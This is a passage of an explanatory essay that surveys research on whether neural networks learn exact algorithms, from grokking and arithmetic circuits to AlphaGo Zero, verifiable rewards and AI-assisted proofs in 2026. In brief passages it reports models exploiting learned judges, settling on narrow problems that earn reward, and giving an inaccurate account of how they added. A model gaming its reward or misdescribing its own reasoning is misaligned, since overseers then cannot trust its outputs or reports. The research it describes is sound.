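Graves and colleagues trained a Neural Turing Machine, a network with a table it can write to and read from, to copy sequences of up to 20 random items, then tested it on longer ones. It copied 50 items with very few mistakes. At 120 it wrote one item twice, which moved every later item back one place. A standard recurrent network without the table failed on sequences not much longer than 20. The Neural Turing Machine stored each item in the next free row, then went back to the start and read the rows in order,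 much as a programmer would. When it learned to sort, it chose a row for each item according to the item's priority and then read down the table. It was worse at counting. After training on up to ten repetitions of a sequence, it could produce more than ten but no longer stopped at the right number.

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained a network to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, then tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits and found no errors. The network stores its intermediate results in a grid and applies the same small set of weights at every position, repeating this more times for longer inputs. For each result, the researchers trained 729 versions with different settings and random starting weights, and usually only a few of these still worked at 2,000 bits.

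Testing on random numbers hid a weakness with long carries. In a random binary sum, the chance that a carry runs through $k$ places is $2^{-k}$, so a carry through 20 places starts at a given digit only about once in a million times. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) built sums with long carries, and typical networks failed once the carry passed about 20 places. After long carries were added to the training data, the networks could handle 20 places but not 30.

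Multiplication failed in similar ways. A network that was nearly perfect on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but not if 99 zeros came before each 2. Price and colleagues also trained 1,121 copies of a decimal adder from different random starting weights. Of these, 94% broke down when a carry ran through 7 to 9 digits, 5.5% reached carries of at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. Most copies had therefore not learned addition, even though they got almost every random sum right.

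Networks can learn exact arithmetic with step-by-step training. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) describes small networks that made no errors on long, highly regular numbers as far as the researchers could test, in both binary and decimal. Binary addition took only 20 training examples. But those examples recorded each step of an expert program, so the networks learned to carry out a known procedure rather than discover one from questions and answers.

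### Adding on a circle

The clearest case of a network discovering an exact method involves modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 is 130, which wraps around to 17. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tasks of this kind. They found that a network could answer all its training questions while doing no better than chance on new ones, and then, after much more training, answer all the new ones correctly too. They named this delayed jump grokking.

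In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got all the training pairs right, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the other 70% right.

The network had learned to place each number on a circle. At a given frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times kn/113$. For $k = 14$, leaving out full turns, the example works like this:

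| Number | Calculation | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 360° × 840/113 | 156.1° |
| 70 | 360° × 980/113 | 242.1° |
| Sum of the two angles | 398.2° − 360° | 38.2° |
| 17 | 360° × 238/113 | 38.2° |

The sum of the two angles is the angle of the right answer. This holds even when the sum of the numbers wraps around, because adding 113 to a number moves it a whole number of turns around the circle.

The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it adds angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

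$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B.$$

This gives $(-0.914)(-0.468) - (0.405)(-0.884) = 0.786$, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38.2°, so an answer at exactly 38.2° scores 1.

One circle is not enough. At $k = 14$, the number 25 sits only 3.2° from 17 and scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network output 25 instead. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. At $k = 35$, the numbers 17 and 25 are 172° apart. If all five circles counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score about 1.4.

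Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. When they removed the five frequencies from its output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas from the circle method, and accuracy did not change. This is much stronger evidence than high accuracy alone, because the network still worked when parts of it were replaced with the proposed algorithm.

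They also saw why the jump came late. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it built the circle method, though its accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. Then it lost the memorised answers, and that accuracy rose sharply. The cause was weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every weight and so favours the circle method, which needs smaller weights than storing the answers does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never made the jump. As Gwern's story about addition would suggest, a network with enough examples generalised without delay.

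The method is exact, but the network handles only 113 numbers, each of which almost certainly appeared many times in training. It had to fill in the missing entries of a finite table, which is easier than Marcus's test, where one digit never changed during training.

Networks can learn other modular tasks just as neatly, though researchers may not recognise the method at first. When networks learned modular multiplication, their weights looked like a jumble of every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the use of an analysis tool suited to addition. The networks were turning multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which equals 5 modulo 7, as does $2 \times 6 = 12$. Once the researchers sorted numbers by these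 exponents, the networks' method looked as clean as it does for addition. This is a real example of Furman's point about the games console, that a network can look messy only because of how people examine it.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. While a model solved a problem such as 226 − 68, they replaced the activity of individual parts with activity from a different problem and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, around 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, performed most of the computation.

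Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder. Each rule only makes some answers more likely. A rule for answers from 150 to 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 would together favour 158, 168 and 178, and a few more rules could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

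They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. In Pythia-6.9B, the model whose training they followed, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero. The same rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy early in training, and no better method replaced them. When Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant rules, but their combined effect was too weak to produce the right answer.

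Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a slightly newer Llama model. They found that all three represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 100, 47 is at 169.2° and 38 is at 136.8°. Adding these angles gives 306°, the position of 85. The circle that repeats every 10 separately gives the last digit, 5. When the researchers replaced a model's internal state for a number with the matching point on the helix, the model recovered the right answer almost as well as when they put back the original state.

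The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 will respond to sums with a certain last digit, which looks like a rule about remainders. The main disagreement is over whether such neurons together carry out one method. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is good for sums of numbers below 100, but an exact algorithm that ran correctly would not miss about a fifth of those sums, as GPT-J (80.5% right) and Pythia (77.2%) did. Llama got 98% right.

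Other studies support a middle position:

- Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Asked how it got there, the model described carrying the one, so its own account is poor evidence of what it does.
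- *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds in a wide range of models.
- *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that use the circles to add, and that also help the model with cyclic concepts.
- *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues described mostly follow the same rules whether a sum appears in digits, words or code.
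- In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that are good at arithmetic show a clear division of labour, with some parts moving information and others combining it. Weaker models don't.

The partial rules work across many sums and several notations, so they are not memorised text. But the philosophy paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) overstates the evidence when it treats the Llama circuit as a truly general and reliable algorithm, and so as a reason to trust the model with sums it hasn't seen. Most of the evidence comes from numbers short enough to fit in a single token, so the model never had to carry across a long row of digits. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a model's internal representation of numbers improved, but its accuracy still collapsed when the sums had more digits. Nikankin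 and colleagues also warned that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

If a model can learn a new task from its prompt alone, training must already have given it some way of learning. Graves and colleagues tested an early version of this idea. They drew 32 random probabilities, one for each possible run of five bits, and used them to generate a sequence of 200 bits. The network had to predict each bit, and every new sequence came with new probabilities. Statistical theory gives the best possible guess that the next bit is 1:

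$$P(1) = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N_1 + N_0 + 1},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_0$ count how often a 1 or a 0 has followed the same five bits so far. After three 1s and one 0, the best guess is 0.7. The network came close to this ideal without quite reaching it, and seemed to use its table to keep the counts. Training on many sequences had produced a procedure that could learn a new one from scratch.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on regression, the task of finding a formula that fits some data. Each prompt contained pairs of $x$ and $y$ that followed a hidden rule $y = wx$, with a different $w$ for each prompt. The model then had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Its predictions came close to those of least squares, the standard statistical method.

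The calculation that attention performs helps to explain this. Suppose a learner starts with the guess $w = 0$ and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared errors. Its new guess is $\eta\sum_i x_i y_i$, and its prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta\sum_i (x_i x_q)\,y_i.$$

Take the examples $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 6)$ with $\eta = 0.2$. The guess for $w$ becomes $0.2 \times (3 + 12) = 3$, so for $x_q = 4$ the prediction is 12, which is correct. Attention works in much the same way, comparing the new input with each earlier one, using the match as a weight and adding up the values. One layer can therefore take one step of gradient descent, and further layers can take more steps. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained simplified transformers on regression and found weights that closely matched this construction.

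The method a network uses can change with its size. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that shallow transformers behaved like gradient descent and deeper ones came closer to the exact statistical solution.

These results come from small networks trained only on regression. They show that a transformer can learn a learning algorithm, but not that language models use this one. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared examples in the prompt with real gradient descent in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompting and gradient descent changed the model's answers in different ways, and the order of the examples mattered much more in the prompt. The add-one experiments of Ye, Jia and Ren show that language models do learn rules from prompts, but nobody has explained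 how as completely as for the small networks.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Each of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid, with every square correct. In one puzzle, the grids contain green outlines, and the change is to fill each enclosed area with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering earlier rules helps little. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the same format, but its puzzles more often combine several rules or apply a rule only in certain contexts.

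People can solve the puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the contests, two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. These results don't show that a typical person would solve them all.

Chollet reported that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and that GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Pretraining had grown enormously in between, so this was good evidence against the idea that larger networks alone would be enough. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7% in December 2024 using six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, only about 12 points higher. The version Chollet tested had trained on three-quarters of the public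 training puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 was harder at first. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest, which had a strict computing budget, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize concluded on its website, "New ideas still needed." Within weeks, larger commercial models did better. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists scores of 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 45.1% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85%, according to LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*.

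The puzzles are now close to solved. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at what Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called "a negligible cost per task". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. In an autumn 2026 ranking by AnotherWrapper, a site that compares AI prices, GPT-6 Astra and the much smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, with Gemini priced at about a thirteenth as much per word. Chollet's team has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive games.

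The newer models still search, but differently from o3 with its thousand attempts. They write out a possible rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. Cost is the best public measure of how much a model searches this way. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, extra reasoning time typically raises a model's score by less and less.

These scores are hard to explain if models only match new inputs to stored answers. A model could still have stored the kinds of rules that puzzle designers like, because the format has been public since 2019 and developers can generate as many similar puzzles as they want for training. The scores also don't show what the weights compute. When a model tests its guesses in writing, much of the procedure takes place in the text, which resembles Chollet's program search with sentences in place of code. He was right that these puzzles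 call for search, but the search didn't need a separate symbolic component.

### Which tasks produce clean algorithms

Networks tend to learn clean algorithms when they train on a single task that nothing simpler can solve. In modular addition, weight decay discouraged networks from memorizing answers, and an approximate rule fails because an answer that is off by one is wrong. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same task.

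The design of the network can also supply part of the algorithm. The Neural Turing Machine had rows of memory that it could step through, and copying requires little else. Training on the steps of a procedure also helps, as it did with the 2025 arithmetic networks and Papailiopoulos's simple computer. In all these cases, people had already given the network much of the solution.

Adding long numbers falls between the two extremes. The rule is short, but few training examples test the hard part, which is carrying through many places. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers trained on addition came to add well, but they learned the leftmost digits first and worked towards the right, the reverse of the school method and of the direction carries travel.

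Language models mostly learn heuristics because they are trained to predict text, and most sums people write are short. A few dozen overlapping rules handle short sums nearly as well as an exact method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found circular representations of numbers in every kind of language model it studied, but these were neatly separated only with certain data, model designs and training methods.

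*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) makes the same point about carrying. A small transformer trained only on multiplication, with its numbers in a suitable format, built an explicit record of each carry. The paper attributes the lack of such a mechanism in large pretrained models to training data that never required one. If that is right, the heuristics come more from how developers trained these models than from any limit of neural networks.

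The same reasoning suggests that, outside arithmetic, training will push a network towards a real procedure when a checker accepts only exactly right answers and the problems are hard enough that partial rules get no reward. In most research, writing and planning, an approximately good answer gets most of the reward, so training should push a network much less to go beyond heuristics.

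## Can a network learn beyond human examples and judge its own ideas?

A checker can mark a network's answers to questions that people wrote, and can also select which examples produced by the network are worth learning from. How far a network can get beyond human examples therefore depends on the source of these judgments, which in a board game is the rules.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of it than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and trained without any human games.

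The network takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. The other is a value $v$ between −1 and 1, an estimate of whether the player to move will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which follows 1,600 possible continuations. At first the search favours moves that the network rates as likely, and later it favours moves that have led to good positions.
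2. The program records the share of the search that went to each move, $\pi_a$, and uses these shares to choose its move.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The result $z$ is 1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that $p$ moves towards $\pi$ and $v$ towards $z$. The new network then guides the next searches.

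The loss is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term is weight decay on the network's weights $\theta$. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B only 0.1. The search tries A first, finds that it leads to a lost position a few moves later, and turns to B. If it ends with 400 visits to A and 1,000 to B, the targets are 0.25 and 0.625, so training lowers A and raises B. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$, and training lowers the value.

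The method works because the search plays much better than the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to copy. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, the finished program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

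After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and eventually played some new ones more often. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, late in its training.

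People still gave the program the rules, the scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. The search used the rules to determine which position follows each move and who had won. Few tasks outside games give a learner both kinds of information.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and the leading shogi program after two. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. But people know the natural laws that govern those problems only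 approximately.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers train language models with a looser version of this idea, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They collect questions with known answers, and a program rewards the model when its final answer matches. If the model solves a problem in two attempts out of eight, training reinforces the reasoning in those two. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, so it can find approaches that no person has written down. It learns by copying its own lucky successes rather than the stronger play of a tree search. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no success to copy.

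Checking only the final answer can miss a bad argument that reaches the right answer. In mathematics, a proof checker solves this problem. Lean, a programming language for proofs, has a small core called the kernel, which checks every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

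In both cases people still choose the questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write those too. Each of its puzzles concerns a short program, an input and the output. For example, a program might reverse a list and then drop the first item, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 1]. The model practises three kinds of puzzle:

- predicting the output from the program and the input
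- finding an input that gives a certain output (for [2, 1], both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 9] are correct)
- writing a program from examples, with some of the examples held back to test it

An ordinary Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. It also rejects puzzles whose programs crash or give different outputs when run twice.

The same model writes and solves the puzzles and earns rewards for both. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, its writer earns

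$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1-\bar r & \text{if } 0 < \bar r < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1.\end{cases}$$

A puzzle gets a reward of 0.8 if the model solves it in two of ten attempts, 0.1 if it solves it in nine, and zero if it always or never solves it. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to puzzles that the model rarely solves.

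The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the result with other versions of the same 7-billion-parameter network, Qwen2.5. The scores are average percentages on standard tests.

| Version | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding version, before | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding version, after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
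| Ordinary instruction-following version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Trained on 57,000 curated questions | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Trained on 484,000 curated questions | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The model gained 15 points in maths after practising only on code, but the "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, this model had already learned programming, arithmetic and English from human text. The ordinary instruction-following version scored 37.0 in maths without any self-made puzzles, so much of the gain may come from bringing out abilities the model had already acquired in pretraining. The same method raised the maths score of another pretrained model, Llama3.1-8B, only from 3.4 to 6.8. Larger versions of the Qwen coding model also gained more than smaller ones.

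A perfect check doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Chen and colleagues describe research in which a model's coding score rose and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, even though the reward came from a real pass-or-fail test. They also report that when models write their own problems, they tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn the reward.

### The mathematics of 2026

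Byrnes wrote in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* in January 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, though he joked that this might already be out of date. A year later, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, people and AI systems working together had solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Much bigger results followed in the second half of 2026.

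The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from some easily found ones, have a real part of exactly ½. If true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result along the way. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the result, and two of the company's mathematicians did. Claude and another employee also produced a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

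In September OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote up the whole result in Lean. On the same day, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published related work that followed a programme two others had begun.

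OpenAI then tried a far larger number of problems. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that the company had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People chose the problems, and the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

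By the Xena Project's count in November, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers had to check the rest themselves. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

People contributed more to OpenAI's zeta manuscripts, one of which showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for this work and that people edited the text of a second manuscript, which gave a weaker limit of 11/12. It drew on earlier techniques by the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, and Dunn helped check it.

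The 3-SAT result, also from October, is a more direct answer to Byrnes's remark. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, each joining three yes-or-no statements with "or", and the task is to find out whether some set of answers satisfies them all. With $n$ unknowns there are $2^n$ possible sets of answers. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every method needs time that grows like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero, and computer scientists had based many other results on it. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster method.

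In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. People had posed the question, but Anthropic said that Claude found the central algorithm with no human input.

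The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, with much more human guidance. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, chose the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also chose the starting point, an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to settle the equivalent question for mathematical objects that behave much like whole numbers. That argument uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

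The project took about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He has said that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve the problem by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

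The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and would run to more than 250,000 pages if written out. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a reviewer named Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, and three other proof checkers accepted the proof. He also confirmed that it uses the standard definition of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematics library and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

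So AI systems can now go well beyond human examples where a verifier exists. It is harder to tell how much judgment the models supplied. Lean rejects false steps, but it doesn't identify which steps are worth trying, and a long proof requires many such choices. Alpöge made some of these choices for the Riemann proof. Claude must have made them itself for the central 3-SAT algorithm, but it might have tried a huge number of ideas with little sense of which were promising.

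### What can stand in for a verifier

Most subjects have nothing like Lean. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a system can use to improve itself, from the most reliable to the least:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, accept only correct answers.
2. Feedback from running something, such as a program's tests, is reliable but incomplete. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.
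3. Learned judges are networks that grade answers. Language models agree with human graders about 80% of the time, but they tend to prefer longer answers and their own work.
4. Self-assessment relies on the model's own confidence, or on how often its answers agree with each other. It is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

In the surveyed papers, systems improved more when they had a signal nearer the top of the list. The survey describes this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. Some of the pattern may also come from the difficulty of measuring progress, since improvement is easier to demonstrate with a strong check than in a field like moral philosophy, where even real improvement would be hard to prove.

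The evidence against unaided self-assessment is fairly strong, though. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were mostly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add more new information again. Another study found that rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce its most confident mistakes.

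If a model is trained hard enough to score well with a learned judge, the true quality of its output rises for a while and then falls as the model learns to exploit the judge. Some developers train the judge as well, which is close to what Byrnes means by discernment that improves. Chen and colleagues think it is still unclear whether this solves the problem or only makes it appear somewhere else.

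Self-assessment does sometimes work. In other work they cite, a model improved at maths, science and coding by answering questions without known answers, then training on the solutions it judged correct. This is roughly the process Pope proposed, but all three subjects have right answers, and a model can often spot a contradiction or redo a calculation.

### Model collapse

A network that trains on its own output also risks model collapse. Chen and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and then degenerate.

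A model trained on another model's output can miss rare facts by chance. Suppose a model mentions a rare fact in one of every 1,000 texts it writes, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those texts. The chance that none of them contains the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it is missing, the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Errors can build up in the same way, as they did when Lee and colleagues' small transformer trained on its own multiplications.

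AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games without collapsing. The rules determined every winner, so the network could not learn to favor a losing strategy merely because it kept playing it. The search produced better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the program added random noise to its choices to keep unusual moves in the data. A language model that trains on its own essays has no outside result, like a win or loss, to correct it.

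Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is in practice. According to one theoretical paper that Chen and colleagues discuss, decline is inevitable if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Other researchers treat collapse as an engineering problem that developers can solve by filtering the data and tying rewards to something real. The two positions are compatible because developers don't have to cut off outside information completely, though nobody has worked out how little is enough.

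### Ideas that no current test can grade

All these signals depend on someone having already decided what counts as a good answer. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that the deepest advances change the question by introducing concepts such as number, entropy or gene. They think two gaps separate current AI from this kind of work.

The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a concept that is worth keeping. Cao and Yang say that a concept $c$ should pay for itself across a family of problems $f$:

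$$\text{len}(c) + \sum_f \text{len}_c(f) < \sum_f \text{len}(f),$$

where $\text{len}(c)$ is the length of the concept's definition, and $\text{len}(f)$ and $\text{len}_c(f)$ are the lengths of the shortest solution to $f$ that a limited search can find without and with the concept. If defining a concept takes 50 symbols and it shortens each solution by 5, it is worth having for 20 problems but not for 5. It should also bring some problems within reach that the same search couldn't solve before.

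They imagine showing scenes of five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never learned any mathematics, and ask whether it would invent the idea of number. They say no current system does this, but report no experiment. They mention DreamCoder, a program-writing system that saves useful routines and reuses them, though only within a narrow formal language. The network that learned modular addition also partly invented an idea, since nobody told it to place numbers on circles, but it could not use the circles for anything else.

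The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept once a system has it. Sometimes a test exists but is slow, as when a drug needs years of trials. Judging a concept is harder when no existing test can detect its value because the problems it will help with don't exist yet. Entropy mattered because of the theories and technologies that people later built on it, and Cao and Yang doubt that a fixed test could have shown its value in advance.

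People can't see that far ahead either. Cao and Yang think human science copes because many researchers follow their own curiosity, and the community finds out later which ideas were useful. They suggest that AI might need large groups of explorers that keep apparently useless ideas for a long time. If so, the verifier gap depends partly on how the search is organised and how long ideas are kept, and existing networks might narrow it if enough of them worked in parallel.

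Lean established that all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are correct, but a verifier can't determine whether a proof contains an idea that will help with other problems. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, which would reveal any such idea.

### Whether judgment carries over

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty if the judgment a model learns on checkable tasks also works on uncheckable ones. The best evidence that judgment carries over between tasks at all comes from models both trained and tested on checkable tasks. Training on Absolute Zero's puzzles raised the Qwen models' maths scores by 11 to 15 points, while comparable models trained on curated coding questions gained an average of 0.65 points. Byrnes pointed out that early reasoning models had also improved on new science and maths problems.

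The evidence is thin and mixed for tasks less like these. Byrnes had heard that the same reasoning models, which are now old, got slightly worse at poetry, but he wasn't sure. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did much less for accuracy. In a separate test, twelve leading models were too optimistic when judging whether research proposals were sound.

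Some habits that help in legal argument, such as looking for contradictions and trying another approach when one fails, probably carry over everywhere. But a model can't learn from solved equations what a court will find persuasive, so it has to learn that from human writing or the outcomes of real cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that no substitute for a verifier is yet nearly as reliable as running a program and looking at the result.

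Developers can also break work that can't be checked as a whole into claims, some of which a program can check. For example, it can confirm that a cited court case exists and that a quotation from it is exact, which leaves less to judgment. Developers can test that remaining judgment in fields where results take a long time to arrive. A model trained only on checkable problems could rank a hundred drug candidates today, and the trials would eventually show whether its ranking was better than the experts'.

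## Can a network keep learning after training ends?

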